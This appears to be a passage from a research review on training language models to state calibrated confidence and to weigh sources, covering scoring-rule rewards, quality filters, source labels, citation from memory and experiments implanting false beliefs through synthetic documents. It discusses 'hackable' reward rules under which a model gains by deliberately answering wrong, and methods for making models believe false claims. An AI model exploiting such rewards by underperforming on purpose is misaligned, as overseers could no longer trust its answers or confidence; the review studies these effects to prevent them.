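For the Brier score, the left-hand side is 1 − 2*p*, which is never above 1, so a bonus of 1 is enough. For the logarithmic score, it is ln((1 − *p*)/*p*), which grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, so no fixed bonus is enough.

Developers can fix the logarithmic rule by limiting the confidences a model may state. If the range is 1% to 99%, the difference can't exceed ln 99, so a bonus of about 4.6 removes the loophole. A model may also fail to find the loophole during training. Damani and colleagues saw a model exploit it on a toy task but not on ordinary factual questions.

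### The same reward from risk thresholds

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula from the abstention thresholds of Kalai and colleagues, which gives a reason for using squared error and weighting it equally with correctness. Wu, Liu and colleagues first stated a threshold *t* in each training question, but this had little effect on the model's answers. They then had the model state a confidence *q* and applied the threshold afterwards, accepting the answer only if *q* was at least *t*.

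For each threshold they rescale the scores so that a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2*t* − 1. This leaves the break-even point at *t*. They then average over all thresholds from 0 to 1. For thresholds below *q* the answer counts, which contributes *q*(2*c* − 1). For thresholds above *q* the model abstains, and those scores add up to *q* − *q*²:

$$\int_0^q (2c-1)\,dt + \int_q^1 (2t-1)\,dt = 2cq - q^2 = c-(q-c)^2$$

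This is exactly the RLCR reward, which equals the average score across an imagined group of users. Each user accepts an answer only when the stated confidence meets their threshold. The thresholds are spread evenly, from users who will accept an answer that is unlikely to be right to users who want near certainty.

The result depends on the scaling. In *BAS*, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) also average evenly over thresholds but keep the original scores, with 0 for abstaining and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer. A right answer then scores *q* and a wrong one scores *q* + ln(1 − *q*). This rule is also proper, but it penalizes confident errors much more, because the unscaled penalty grows without limit as the threshold approaches 1. A wrong answer at 99% confidence loses 3.6 points, compared with 0.98 under RLCR. They proposed BAS to evaluate models, but the formula can also serve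 as a reward.

Wu, Liu and colleagues also consider a case where most users want either any answer at all or near certainty. Averaging over these users gives a logarithmic reward, with confidences cut off just short of 0 and 1. Choosing among these rewards therefore means deciding which users' tolerance for error matters most.

### Which rules reward accuracy and calibration together

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out the full set of safe rules. They allow any smooth pair of functions, *f*(*q*) for a right answer and *g*(*q*) for a wrong one. A rule is "hackable" if a model can sometimes raise its expected reward by deliberately lowering its chance of being right. A rule avoids this, and makes honest confidence a best report, exactly when it meets three conditions:

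- *q f*′(*q*) + (1 − *q*) *g*′(*q*) = 0, so that a small change to an honest report gains nothing on average.
- *f* never falls and *g* never rises as confidence increases.
- As confidence approaches zero, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

The last condition protects accuracy. If a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at zero confidence, the second condition ensures that it also does at every higher confidence. A developer can therefore check any proper rule for the loophole by comparing the two rewards at zero confidence. The table makes this comparison for six rules and gives the expected reward for an honest model.

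| Rule | If right | If wrong | *p* = 30% | *p* = 50% | *p* = 70% | When a deliberate error earns more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | Never |
| RLCR | 1 − (1 − *q*)² | −*q*² | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.49 | Never |
| BAS | *q* | *q* + ln(1 − *q*) | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.34 | Never |
| Brier score only | −(1 − *q*)² | −*q*² | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.21 | Whenever the model is unsure |
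| Correctness with double Brier | 1 − 2(1 − *q*)² | −2*q*² | −0.12 | 0 | 0.28 | Below 50% |
| Correctness with logarithm | 1 + ln *q* | ln(1 − *q*) | −0.31 | −0.19 | 0.09 | Below about 65% |

A deliberate error stated at 0% confidence earns 0 under all six rules, so a negative entry means that the model would earn more by making one. The correctness-only rule passes only because it ignores *q*, which makes every confidence equally good. RLCR barely passes. At zero confidence, right and wrong answers both earn 0, and any extra weight on the Brier term would make a right answer earn less than a wrong one.

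BAS also passes, even though its penalty for a confident error has no limit. The incentive requires a limit only on the penalty for being right at low confidence, so Damani and colleagues are stricter than necessary when they describe the safe rules as bounded ones.

A hackable rule can be hard to spot in training because it favors giving up only on questions the model is unlikely to get right. Tan and colleagues point out that overall accuracy may still rise while this happens. They also suggest designing rules with this incentive for uses where a speculative answer does harm. If a checker counts "I don't know" as wrong, the double Brier rule makes declining the best response when the model's chance of being right is below 50%. But gibberish would earn the same reward, so developers would need something else to make the model say "I don't know" instead.

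Tan and colleagues also prove that the safe rules are the same as weighted averages of abstention scores over risk thresholds, apart from constants added for right and wrong answers. This brings work on scoring rules and abstention under one theory.

Rules with the same best strategy can still penalize mistakes differently. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right. Under RLCR, stating either 50% or 90% gives an expected reward 0.04 lower than stating 70%. Under BAS, the reduction is about 0.05 for stating 50% and about 0.13 for stating 90%, so a model with an uncertain estimate of its chances should err toward lower confidence. Tan and colleagues construct other rules that penalize understatement more than overstatement. These differences matter only because real models' estimates of *p* are inexact.

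### What the guarantees assume

The theorems assume that each question has a definite set of right answers. A yes-or-no forecast meets this requirement once the outcome is known, even if the outcome is partly a matter of chance, because *p* can be the probability of rain as easily as the probability of having remembered a date. But to train a model on forecasts about the next decade, developers would have to wait for the outcomes or use past events that the model may have read about. Essays are harder to fit in because they have no single outcome *c*. An essay can be misleading even when every sentence is accurate, and Tan and colleagues leave partial credit to future work. On a contested question, such as whether a higher minimum wage does more good than harm, people can agree on the facts and still disagree on the answer. Developers could let a panel decide, but the model would then learn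 to predict the panel's decisions.

Even where a right answer exists, the checker may get it wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on such errors, uses ρ⁺ for the chance that a checker accepts a wrong answer and ρ⁻ for the chance that it rejects a right one. If these rates are the same for every answer, the errors multiply the difference in average reward between right and wrong answers by 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, which shrinks the difference but doesn't reverse it as long as the two rates add up to less than 1. Training for accuracy alone can therefore tolerate a fair amount of noise. In a coding experiment from *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), raising both error rates from 5% to 30% lowered the peak score on unit tests only from 0.892 to 0.869, though these were single runs.

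Stated confidence has no such protection. Under a proper rule, the best report is the chance that the checker will accept the answer:

$$q = \rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,p$$

If the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers (ρ⁺) and rejects 20% of right ones (ρ⁻), a model that is right 90% of the time should state 73% confidence to maximize its reward. That matches how often the checker accepts its answers but understates how often they are right. Damani and colleagues found that checker errors could make training on mathematics unstable, so they kept only problems with numerical answers, which software can check almost perfectly. Software can't check essays that reliably, so the checker is a human rater or another model. Its errors probably depend on style, so a model could learn to be confident in whatever sounds persuasive. For contested questions, developers can't estimate the checker's error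 rates because they have no agreed answers to compare its verdicts with.

The basic theorems also assume that each answer has one confidence. That works for a person's birthday, but an essay can contain both near-certain claims and guesses. Wu, Liu and colleagues have the model attach a confidence to each step of a solution, but they have a grade only for the final answer, so they must combine the steps' confidences into one number before scoring it. If they multiply, ten steps at 80% each give 11% for the whole solution. That 11% may be reasonable for a doubtful solution even if 80% is far too high for most of its steps. Using the lowest confidence instead gives the model a reason to find its weakest step, but the proof still covers only the combined number.

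*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends RLCR to questions with several plausible answers, such as a medical diagnosis from a few symptoms. The model lists a fixed number of answers, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average Brier score across the list. The model still has an incentive to give likely answers, because averaging only reduces the weight of each Brier term. A forecast of next year's inflation could take this form if developers divided the possible figures into ranges. A contested question doesn't fit, because 50% confidence might mean that the evidence is thin or that people want different things.

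Finally, the theorems identify the best strategy but don't guarantee that training will find it. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, has the model respond to each question several times and reinforces the responses that score above the group's average. The standard version also divides by the spread of scores within the group. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, show that this division can make a model overconfident even with a proper reward when outcomes are partly random, as they are in forecasting. Once the model's reported probabilities are mostly high, its scores vary more when the event doesn't happen than when it does. Dividing by the spread therefore gives less weight to the cases that should correct the overconfidence. In their simulation with a logarithmic reward, the standard version pushed predictions to the extremes and produced a calibration error of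 0.24, compared with less than 0.01 without the division. Damani and colleagues and Tan and colleagues both leave the division out.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports another obstacle, a conflict between the updates that improve accuracy and those that improve calibration. It proposes rewarding the reasoning and the stated confidence separately. The conflict is consistent with the theorem of Damani and colleagues, since the same strategy can be best for both goals even if training updates that help one hurt the other. Finding that strategy is likely to be even harder for essays, because a single score at the end gives the optimiser little information about which of fifty claims deserved more doubt.

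These proofs also don't show that a model that reaches the optimum on its training questions will be well calibrated on others. Developers can train on trivia and mathematics because they can check the answers. They can't check the answers to most contested questions, so any good calibration there has to transfer from subjects with checkable answers.

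## Experiments: filtering training text and labelling it by source

Rewards for honest confidence only work on questions whose answers can be checked. Developers can filter and label training text without knowing the answer to any particular question, so these methods could in principle improve answers on contested subjects too. But developers still need a way to tell good documents from bad ones, and most of the measures they use have little to do with reliability.

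### How quality filters work

The web text used in pretraining includes many badly formatted and uninformative pages. To remove them, developers score every document with a small classifier, called a quality filter, and drop those with low scores. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Béthune and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. Developers pick a small reference set that they consider good and train the classifier to tell its documents from ordinary web pages. Each page's score is the classifier's estimate of how likely the page is to belong to the reference set. Meta used Wikipedia as the reference set for its LLaMA models, while the developers of DCLM, a widely used open dataset, used answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" and a collection of example instructions and responses.

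A perfect classifier would give a document the score

$$\text{score} = \frac{R}{R+W}$$

where *R* is how common such documents are in the reference set and *W* is how common they are on the web. Suppose biographies make up 10% of both, while chemistry lessons make up 1% of the reference set and 0.1% of the web. If the classifier can only tell types of document apart, biographies score 0.5 and chemistry lessons score 0.91. A strict filter therefore keeps the chemistry lessons, even though the reference set has ten times as many biographies.

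When Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters, stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but often made the models worse at predicting the reference set used for filtering. Accuracy on ARC-Easy was highest when ARC-Easy was the reference set. The researchers conclude that the filter's scores measure similarity to the reference set in style or subject more than they measure quality.

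*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers built FineWeb-Edu, another popular dataset. They used Llama 3 to rate 410,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, trained a smaller model to predict the ratings, and kept only pages that scored 3 or more after rounding.

Neither filter checks whether a document is true. A clear, well-organised lesson teaching the myth that humans use only 10% of their brains could pass both, and an accurate forum post could fail because it was written hastily.

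### What filtering does to truthfulness

Studies of filters mostly report benchmark accuracy. *TBDFiltering* (2026), for example, reuses FineWeb-Edu's rating prompt and evaluates the resulting filter on eight standard tasks. Better scores on such tasks don't show that a model repeats fewer myths or that its confidence is lower when it is more likely to be wrong.

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) include a small direct test of filtering. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from DCLM, and a second model on only the 70% of DCLM documents that a classifier scored highest. The extra filtering raised the score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, from 35.2% to 37.8%. However, a third model also reached 37.8% without the extra filtering, by training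 on 80 billion more tokens. Each model was trained only once and tested on at most 1,000 questions, so chance could explain much of the 2.6-point gain. DCLM's developers had already filtered the data with the same classifier, so even the first model was trained on strictly filtered text.

Filtering may not improve accuracy when developers have enough computing power. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and made five filtered versions that kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of the text. Models with at least 330 million parameters did better when trained for long enough on the unfiltered text than on any filtered version. The researchers project that reaching this point with the full crawl would take about 10³⁰ calculations, roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training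 runs, so filtering still makes sense for now.

Their main measure was how well a model predicts other text, which is not a close measure of truthfulness. Adding documents with the words in random order also improved prediction. They briefly checked the facts in Common Crawl by searching for documents related to exam questions in four subjects and asking GPT-5-mini whether each document supported or refuted the correct answer. In astronomy, biology and medical genetics, supporting documents outnumbered refuting ones by 12 to 16 times, and in world religions the search found no refuting documents. This is reassuring about textbook facts but is much weaker evidence about popular myths, which survive because many people repeat them.

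A more informative experiment would remove false claims from the training text and then count the false claims the trained model makes. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) takes this approach with fine-tuning documents, so it doesn't establish what filtering out false claims would do in pretraining.

There is even less evidence on calibration, because these filtering studies measure prediction and accuracy but not models' stated confidence. Filtering may leave more facts that appear only once in the training text, which Kalai and colleagues link to hallucination. If a fact appears in 50 documents and a filter keeps 2% of documents at random, one mention remains on average. Real filters aren't random and may keep the most informative mentions, but a developer who filters heavily should check whether the model has become more likely to guess.

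### Labelling documents by source

Developers can label documents instead of dropping them. Gao and colleagues put the website's name at the start of each document, so a Wikipedia article began with "URL: en.wikipedia.org". They included the label in the model's input but didn't train the model to predict it. They removed the labels for the last 10% of training so that the model would also work without them.

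Gao and colleagues' 1.6-billion-parameter model, trained on labelled text, matched the average benchmark score of a model trained without labels while using 33% less data. Labels also helped at 600 million, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, then compared several kinds of label on FineWeb-Edu, and *Beyond URLs* extended the comparison to more detailed labels. The table gives average benchmark scores. Gao and colleagues used different tests from the other two studies, so only scores within a study are comparable.

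| Study | Model and training text | Label | Without label | With label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 1.6 billion parameters, 160 billion tokens | Website name | 55.7 | 56.7 |
| | | Random code for each website | 55.7 | 56.7 |
| | | Short topic written by a model | 55.7 | 56.6 |
| Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi | 1.5 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | Full web address | 46.7 | 47.8 |
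| | | Quality score, whole numbers | 46.7 | 46.6 |
| | | Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Fan, Hashemi and colleagues | 1.5 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | Full web address | 46.7 | 47.7 |
| | | Quality score, ten times finer | 46.7 | 47.3 |
| | | Topic and format, free text | 46.7 | 47.3 |

With full web addresses as labels, the model needed 60 billion tokens to match the unlabelled model's score at 100 billion. Whole-number quality scores didn't speed up learning, but the finer scores sped it up about as much as addresses did. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues think labels need to be detailed to help. FineWeb-Edu contains only documents that scored 3 or more, so a whole-number score could take just three values. Using addresses and fine scores together helped early in training, but by the end the model did no better than one without labels.

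These gains are small and depend somewhat on the setup. Addresses added 1.1 points when the prompt included five worked examples, but only 0.2 when it included none. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi also tried Gao and colleagues' method, with its unlabelled final stage, and found no average gain, possibly because they used different data and tests.

The speed-up probably did not come from the model learning which sites to trust. The random codes worked as well as real names, so the benefit did not depend on what a name reveals about a site's reputation. The model could still have learned that documents with a certain code tend to be accurate, but topic labels, which carry no information about the source, worked about as well. Gao and colleagues suggest that labels help mainly by grouping similar documents. Full addresses may also help partly because they often contain the page's title, which reveals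 some of the words to come.

Some evidence suggests that labels affect the quality of answers. Gao and colleagues put different web addresses in front of questions from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. Accuracy was 60.9% with the address of a trivia site, 53.6% with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive content, and 54.7% with no address. The labelled model also scored 38.5% on TruthfulQA, against 35.2% for the unlabelled one. The trivia result may have more to do with format than with trust, since a trivia site's pages probably look like test questions. The TruthfulQA score again comes from a single run, and it is only 0.7 points higher than that of the unlabelled model trained on more data.

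None of the three studies tested whether a model believes the better source when two disagree. The two FineWeb-Edu studies could hardly have done so, because the filter had already removed the low-scoring pages. Experiments with deliberately unreliable sources address this question more directly. The three studies also didn't measure stated confidence or check whether the effects of labels survive post-training.

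Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, trained models on 41.9 billion tokens of English-language news, with or without labels giving each article's web address, country and continent. They tested the models on questions whose answers depend on the country, such as when the school year starts. They asked each question twice, naming a different country in the prompt each time, and counted how often the model's preference shifted towards the locally correct answer in both cases. Training with labels raised this rate from 6.0% to 7.8% for models with 1 billion parameters and from 21.4% to 24.1% for models with 3 billion. Labels helped the models connect facts to places, but the larger models had most of this ability without them.

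Labelling has since spread beyond small experiments. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a large open model, describes labels for content type, language, subject and source. Their stated purpose is to help the model learn faster and more efficiently, so a developer can adopt source labels without trying to teach the model about reliability.

### Citing documents from memory

A label in front of a document doesn't teach a model to name its sources, because the model only reads the label and never has to produce it. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, trained a model to do this without looking anything up. Their method has two stages:

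- Continue pretraining on documents that each contain a unique identifier, so that the model can link the facts to the identifier.
- Fine-tune on questions whose answers end with the identifier of a supporting document.

The researchers used TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and 100,000 short documents about invented people. The fine-tuning examples came from half of the documents and the test questions came from the other half, so the model had to rely on links it had learned in the first stage.

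The identifier's position greatly affected how well the model cited documents. When the identifier appeared only once, at the beginning or end of a document, the model cited poorly even though it could answer most of the questions. Khalifa and colleagues think it had linked the identifier to the document as a whole rather than to individual facts. When the identifier followed every sentence, 47% of the model's correct answers came with the right citation, but this added about 80% to the training text and made the model worse at predicting ordinary prose. An alternative that added less to the training text was to put the identifier at the end and teach the model to recite the rest of the document before citing it. In all these tests, the software allowed only identifiers that existed, so the model could cite the wrong document but couldn't invent one.

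The method also depended on data augmentation, in this case training on several copies of each document with the sentences in a different order. Repeating a fact in other documents improved the answers but not the citations, which improved only with reordered copies of the same document.

Citing real documents is much harder. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and invented documents, with titles as identifiers. Adding a title to the end of each passage mostly failed. The paper's alternative, Active Indexing, uses another model to write new training examples from the documents. Some examples contain a document's title and a question about its contents, while others contain a question and an answer that cites several documents. The table shows the percentage of correct citations for Qwen 2.5 7B with each method and for GPT-4.1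 without special training.

| Source of the answers | Title at the end | Active Indexing | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 24.1 | 30.9 | 23.0 |
| Web pages | 8.9 | 29.3 | 0.0 |
| Scientific papers | 2.4 | 32.6 | 0.0 |
| Invented documents | 2.4 | 24.4 | Not tested |

The comparison is harsh on GPT-4.1 because Huang and colleagues couldn't restrict it to real titles, and a language model had made up the titles of the web pages. For papers and invented documents, they also counted only one document as correct, even if others supported the answer. Still, about 70% of the best method's citations were wrong, too many for a reader to rely on.

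A further test on the invented documents shows why simple repetition doesn't work. More passes over the same text raised the share of full documents that the model could match to their titles from 27% to 75%, but the share of its own answers that it could match to the right document fell from 8% to 6%. With Active Indexing, these shares were 95% and 54%. The model needs practice at using the titles as well as memorising them. To provide this practice, the main version of Active Indexing added seven times as much text as the original documents contained, which would be a huge addition to a full pretraining corpus. Khalifa and colleagues suggest training models to cite only a selection of reliable sources.

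Later work has mostly used an easier version of the task. In *DebugLM* (2026), Mo, Liu and colleagues train a model to name the dataset behind an answer instead of the document. The model picked the right dataset out of five about 96% of the time. A separate classifier with 1 billion parameters did slightly better, at about 98%, although methods outside the model struggled when the answers were single letters. Knowing the dataset can help a developer find the cause of bad behavior, but it doesn't give a reader a specific document to check.

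*DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) uses a separate program to cite sources by searching the training documents for the one that best supports an answer. Among 3,537 invented articles, the program ranked the right one in its top ten 52% of the time, compared with 37% for the best ordinary search method.

A correct citation from memory also doesn't prove that the model learned the claim from that document. In the study by Khalifa and colleagues, each fact came from only one document, so the document that supported an answer was also where the model had learned it. On the web, thousands of pages may state the same fact. Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2023), in *Who Are All The Stochastic Parrots Imitating?*, argue that this doesn't matter much, because a reader can check a claim against any document that supports it. That seems right for readers, but a developer who wants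 to find and remove the cause of an error needs the document that influenced the model. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey, notes that current models aren't designed with this link between document and output in mind.

### Who decides which sources are good?

Filters, quality scores and lists of citable documents require someone to rank sources, and people disagree about even familiar ones. LLaMA's developers used Wikipedia as their standard of good text, and Khalifa and colleagues give it as an example of a source known to be reliable, but Shaier and colleagues write that everyone knows Wikipedia "is not a reliable source for citation".

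*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) provides evidence that filters favor some groups' writing. Gururangan and colleagues applied the kind of quality filter used for GPT-3 to articles from American high school newspapers. The filter was more likely to rate an article as high quality if it came from a larger school or from a wealthier, better educated or more urban area. The scores also didn't correspond to factual accuracy, which makes the bias harder to defend as a side effect of selecting reliable text.

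The effect of filtering is more obvious for languages other than English. The English filter that Mohri and colleagues tested removes about 72% of the crawl. Another common filter requires at least two uses of frequent English words such as "the" and "with", so an accurate page in Swahili would probably fail. A developer who wants an English-language model may accept this, but it makes the model worse for people who use it in other languages. Shaier and colleagues point out that false statements are already a more severe problem in languages with little training text.

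One response is to stop filtering. The results of Mohri and colleagues suggest that this may eventually not reduce accuracy, but it is still too expensive, and an unfiltered crawl overrepresents whoever publishes most online. Labelling is a more practical compromise because it keeps the disputed documents. Gao and colleagues' results with random codes suggest that developers can get the speed-up by recording where a document came from, without rating it, but someone still has to choose which sources the model should rely on when it answers.

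Developers could leave that choice to an outside rating service. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a study of how models that read images and text judge news outlets, compares the models' judgements with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. It calls those ratings contested and centred on the English-speaking world, and treats agreement with them as agreement with one professional standard, not as proof that an outlet is reliable. The study also finds that models already treat some outlets as more credible than others, so a model whose developers decline to rate sources will still have whatever preferences it picked up from its training text.

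Shaier and colleagues propose judging a source by explicit criteria: when it appeared, whether it is credible and unbiased, how often others cite it, whether its author is known, and whether its claims are still relevant. Publishing the criteria would at least let outsiders object to them. The date and number of citations are easy to check, but people disagree about which sources are credible and unbiased, and counting citations favors sources that are already prominent.

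It would be better to rate a source by its record on checkable claims than by its style or fame. The record would have to be specific to a subject and a place, since an American website that is right about when school starts in Ohio can be wrong for a reader in Australia. It would help less on contested questions, where people may disagree about which of the source's past claims were correct.

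## Experiments: training on unreliable, contradictory or false text

A model might learn which sources to trust partly through training. If one newspaper usually agrees with the rest of the corpus and another usually contradicts it, a model could in principle learn to give more weight to new claims from the first. Researchers have looked for this effect by training models on text they knew to be unreliable, contradictory or false. They often write that a model "believes" a claim, meaning that it answers and acts as if the claim were true.

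### Learning a source's track record

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, used sources with no reputation outside the experiment. They took facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced the names with random aliases, so that a training question might be "What did xyz do?" with the answer "Queen". Separate training examples defined the aliases, for instance by linking xyz to Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two random character strings, or tags, that stood in for sources. Definitions with the reliable tag always fitted the questions and answers about the alias, while those with the unreliable tag never did. For example, an alias with the unreliable tag might be defined as Socrates but have answers that were true only of someone who lived in Britain.

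The training had two stages:

- Fine-tune Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on tagged definitions and questions, so that it could learn which tag to rely on.
- Fine-tune it again on definitions of new aliases, with the same tags but no questions.

The researchers then asked the model about the new aliases. It answered as if a definition were true more often when the definition carried the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the differences, averaged over 20 runs, "small but significant". The gap was wider when they asked directly for the name behind an alias, although overall accuracy was lower. The model made more use of the definitions tagged as reliable even though it learned to predict the text of both kinds equally well, and nothing in the second stage rewarded it for treating the tags differently.

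The gap grew as the tags became better guides to reliability. When only half of the definitions with each tag were right, the tag made no difference. When the tags were right 95% of the time, the model absorbed wrong definitions with the reliable tag better than right definitions with the unreliable one, even though it had also trained on questions that showed which definitions were right.

The effect first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. This may be partly because small models lack background knowledge that the task requires, such as where Socrates lived. In a version that used numbers instead of people, the researchers found a weak effect even in a tiny model trained from scratch.

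The effect was reliable only when the definition ended with the person's name. When the name came before the alias, the model did very badly on direct questions whichever tag it saw, which fits earlier evidence that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". The effect was weaker or absent when the tag came last, which suggests that a source label should come before the claim.

In the second stage, some definitions carried a tag that the model had never seen. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on these definitions than on those with the reliable tag. The researchers write that they are unsure why, and that the reliable tag did better when they merged the two stages into one. So the experiment shows that the model treats a source with a good record differently from one with a bad record, but not that it believes a source with a good record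 more than an unknown source.

The model also seemed not to store where its information came from. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a simple classifier on activations recorded while the model answered questions, and the classifier couldn't predict which tag an alias's definition had carried. It succeeded when the alias came before the tag in the definition, so the information isn't always lost. But a model can apparently learn more from reliable sources without being able to name them. This kind of training therefore wouldn't replace training in attribution.

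### Which claims prevail when documents disagree

Web pages differ in style, even though they aren't labelled for reliability. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, fine-tuned LLaMA 2 7B on biographies of 1,000 invented people. Each person had two conflicting sets of details, such as different birthplaces, written in different styles. The model gave higher probability to the newspaper version than to the novel version in 63.9% of test statements. It preferred newspapers to social media in 60.7%, and well-spelled text to badly spelled text in 59.5%. With no preference, each figure would be 50%. The preference for newspapers over novels held even when the test statements were written in the style of a novel, so the model wasn't simply matching their style. In the Pythia family, larger models preferred newspapers to social media more strongly.

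Li and colleagues suspected that models favor formal text because it usually agrees with other text in pretraining. To test this, they attributed conflicting biographies to invented newspapers and added unsourced biographies that supported one newspaper or the other. The model showed almost no preference when both newspapers had equal support, but when one had more, it favored that newspaper's claims about other people too. As in the experiment with random tags, the model learned from agreement with the rest of the training text. Agreement is a poor guide if the rest of the text is wrong. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could make the sources that repeat them look reliable.

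*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tests whether training a model to predict text makes it favor true statements over false ones when the two don't differ in source or style. Krestnikov trained models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a right solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in some corpora and followed a single false rule for each type of problem in others.

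The usual way to test such a model is to compare the right answer with one wrong answer and count how often the right one gets the higher probability. This makes the preference look much larger than it is. Suppose a problem has 12 possible errors, which was the average here, and the model gives 50% of its probability to the right answer and divides the rest evenly among the errors. Each error gets about 4%, so the right answer wins every comparison, although the model gives right and wrong answers the same total probability. Krestnikov instead compares the right answer with all the possible errors together:

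$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{right}) + \sum_i P(\text{wrong}_i)}$$

A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training text scores exactly 50%. At 86 million parameters, the right answer's share against random errors was 59.0%. Counting only the error that was in the corpus would have raised this to 77.6%, and the usual win-or-lose test gave 87.4%. The usual test therefore exaggerated the excess over 50% about fourfold. Krestnikov's first version had relied on the usual test, where the score rose from 47% to 79% when the corpus used two false rules instead of one. He withdrew that argument because the right answer's share was almost unchanged (47.9% and 47.8%).

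The test still has practical value, because a model that writes its most probable answer can be right just because its errors are spread across many different answers. At 86 million parameters, the model trained on random errors solved 52.8% of new problems, and the one trained on consistent errors solved 35.5%.

Against a single false rule, the right answer's share was between 43.5% and 48.8% at the four model sizes up to 86 million parameters. It came closer to 50% after Krestnikov adjusted for the wrong solutions being slightly shorter, so there was no real preference either way. The exception was a false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution. Against that rule, the right answer's share was 55.6%, which Krestnikov can't explain.

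Larger models didn't do better. Between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters, the share was 54.5% to 56.8% against random errors and about 50% against one consistent rule. It fell to about 44% when a digit in the problem determined which error appeared, although the right answer was still more probable than that particular error. Krestnikov can't tell whether these models had moved towards the false answers or had just become less sure of the right one. In either case, the result depended on whether the model could predict the error. Typing mistakes are hard to predict, but popular myths are consistent and can be more common than the truth. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs, and at 80% it did so in 90%. The usual test is fair here because each problem has only one false answer. Repetition can have a similar effect within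 a prompt. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found in *Whose Facts Win?* that repeating a claim from less credible sources can reverse a model's preference for credible ones.

### Documents marked as false

If the text alone doesn't reveal a consistent falsehood, a developer could add a note that does. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested such notes in a larger study of how deeply models can come to believe false claims. They used 24 false claims, ranging from plausible accounts of recent events to plainly absurd physics. For each claim, they had a model write about 40,000 documents that treated it as true, such as news articles and textbook passages, and then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

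Models applied most of the beliefs to related tasks. For example, a model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F used the higher temperature when writing code for a smart oven. Most beliefs also survived when another model argued against them for four turns, or when the researchers told the model that its training had included something false. Beliefs that contradicted basic science, such as a changed law of gravity, were more fragile.

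Slocum and colleagues then put a warning at the top of every document, saying that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also listed the false parts. Both warnings weakened the model's belief in the absurd claims but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. A prefix that called the document a fake from "Makebelievistan" did no better. The model could easily recognise the documents as untrustworthy when asked, but it still learned their claims.

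Telling the model to pretend did work. The researchers trained it on conversations instead of documents. Each conversation began with an instruction that set out the false claims, said they were false and told the model to act as if they were true. When the researchers later removed the instruction, the model didn't believe the claims. Slocum and colleagues think the training affected a role the model was playing rather than its ordinary behavior. Another possible explanation is that the model had less need to learn the claims because it could copy them from the instruction. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* offers some support for this explanation.

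In that 2026 paper, researchers put the relevant claim in the prompt of each training document, and the resulting belief was too weak to hold up when challenged in conversation. But they also used far fewer documents per claim, which could account for the difference.

The apparent credibility of the documents also made little difference. Belief stayed about the same when Slocum and colleagues rewrote them to cite well-known institutions, invented ones or none at all. Other experiments may have found a preference for reliable tags and newspaper style because they made sources compete or gave them a track record. Here, all the documents about the claim agreed, and no source had a history of being wrong.

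The difference may come from what the model has to predict. A warning at the top of a false document doesn't change the words that follow, so the model has to learn the false story to predict them. The tags in the experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues were useful because they indicated whether a definition would help predict answers elsewhere. When those researchers skipped the first stage and used "is" and "is not" as tags, the model absorbed the "is" statements better on direct questions about names, but not on questions about facts such as where the person lived. On this account, a label affects what a model believes only after the model has learned from other examples that the label predicts which text is useful, however clear its wording is.

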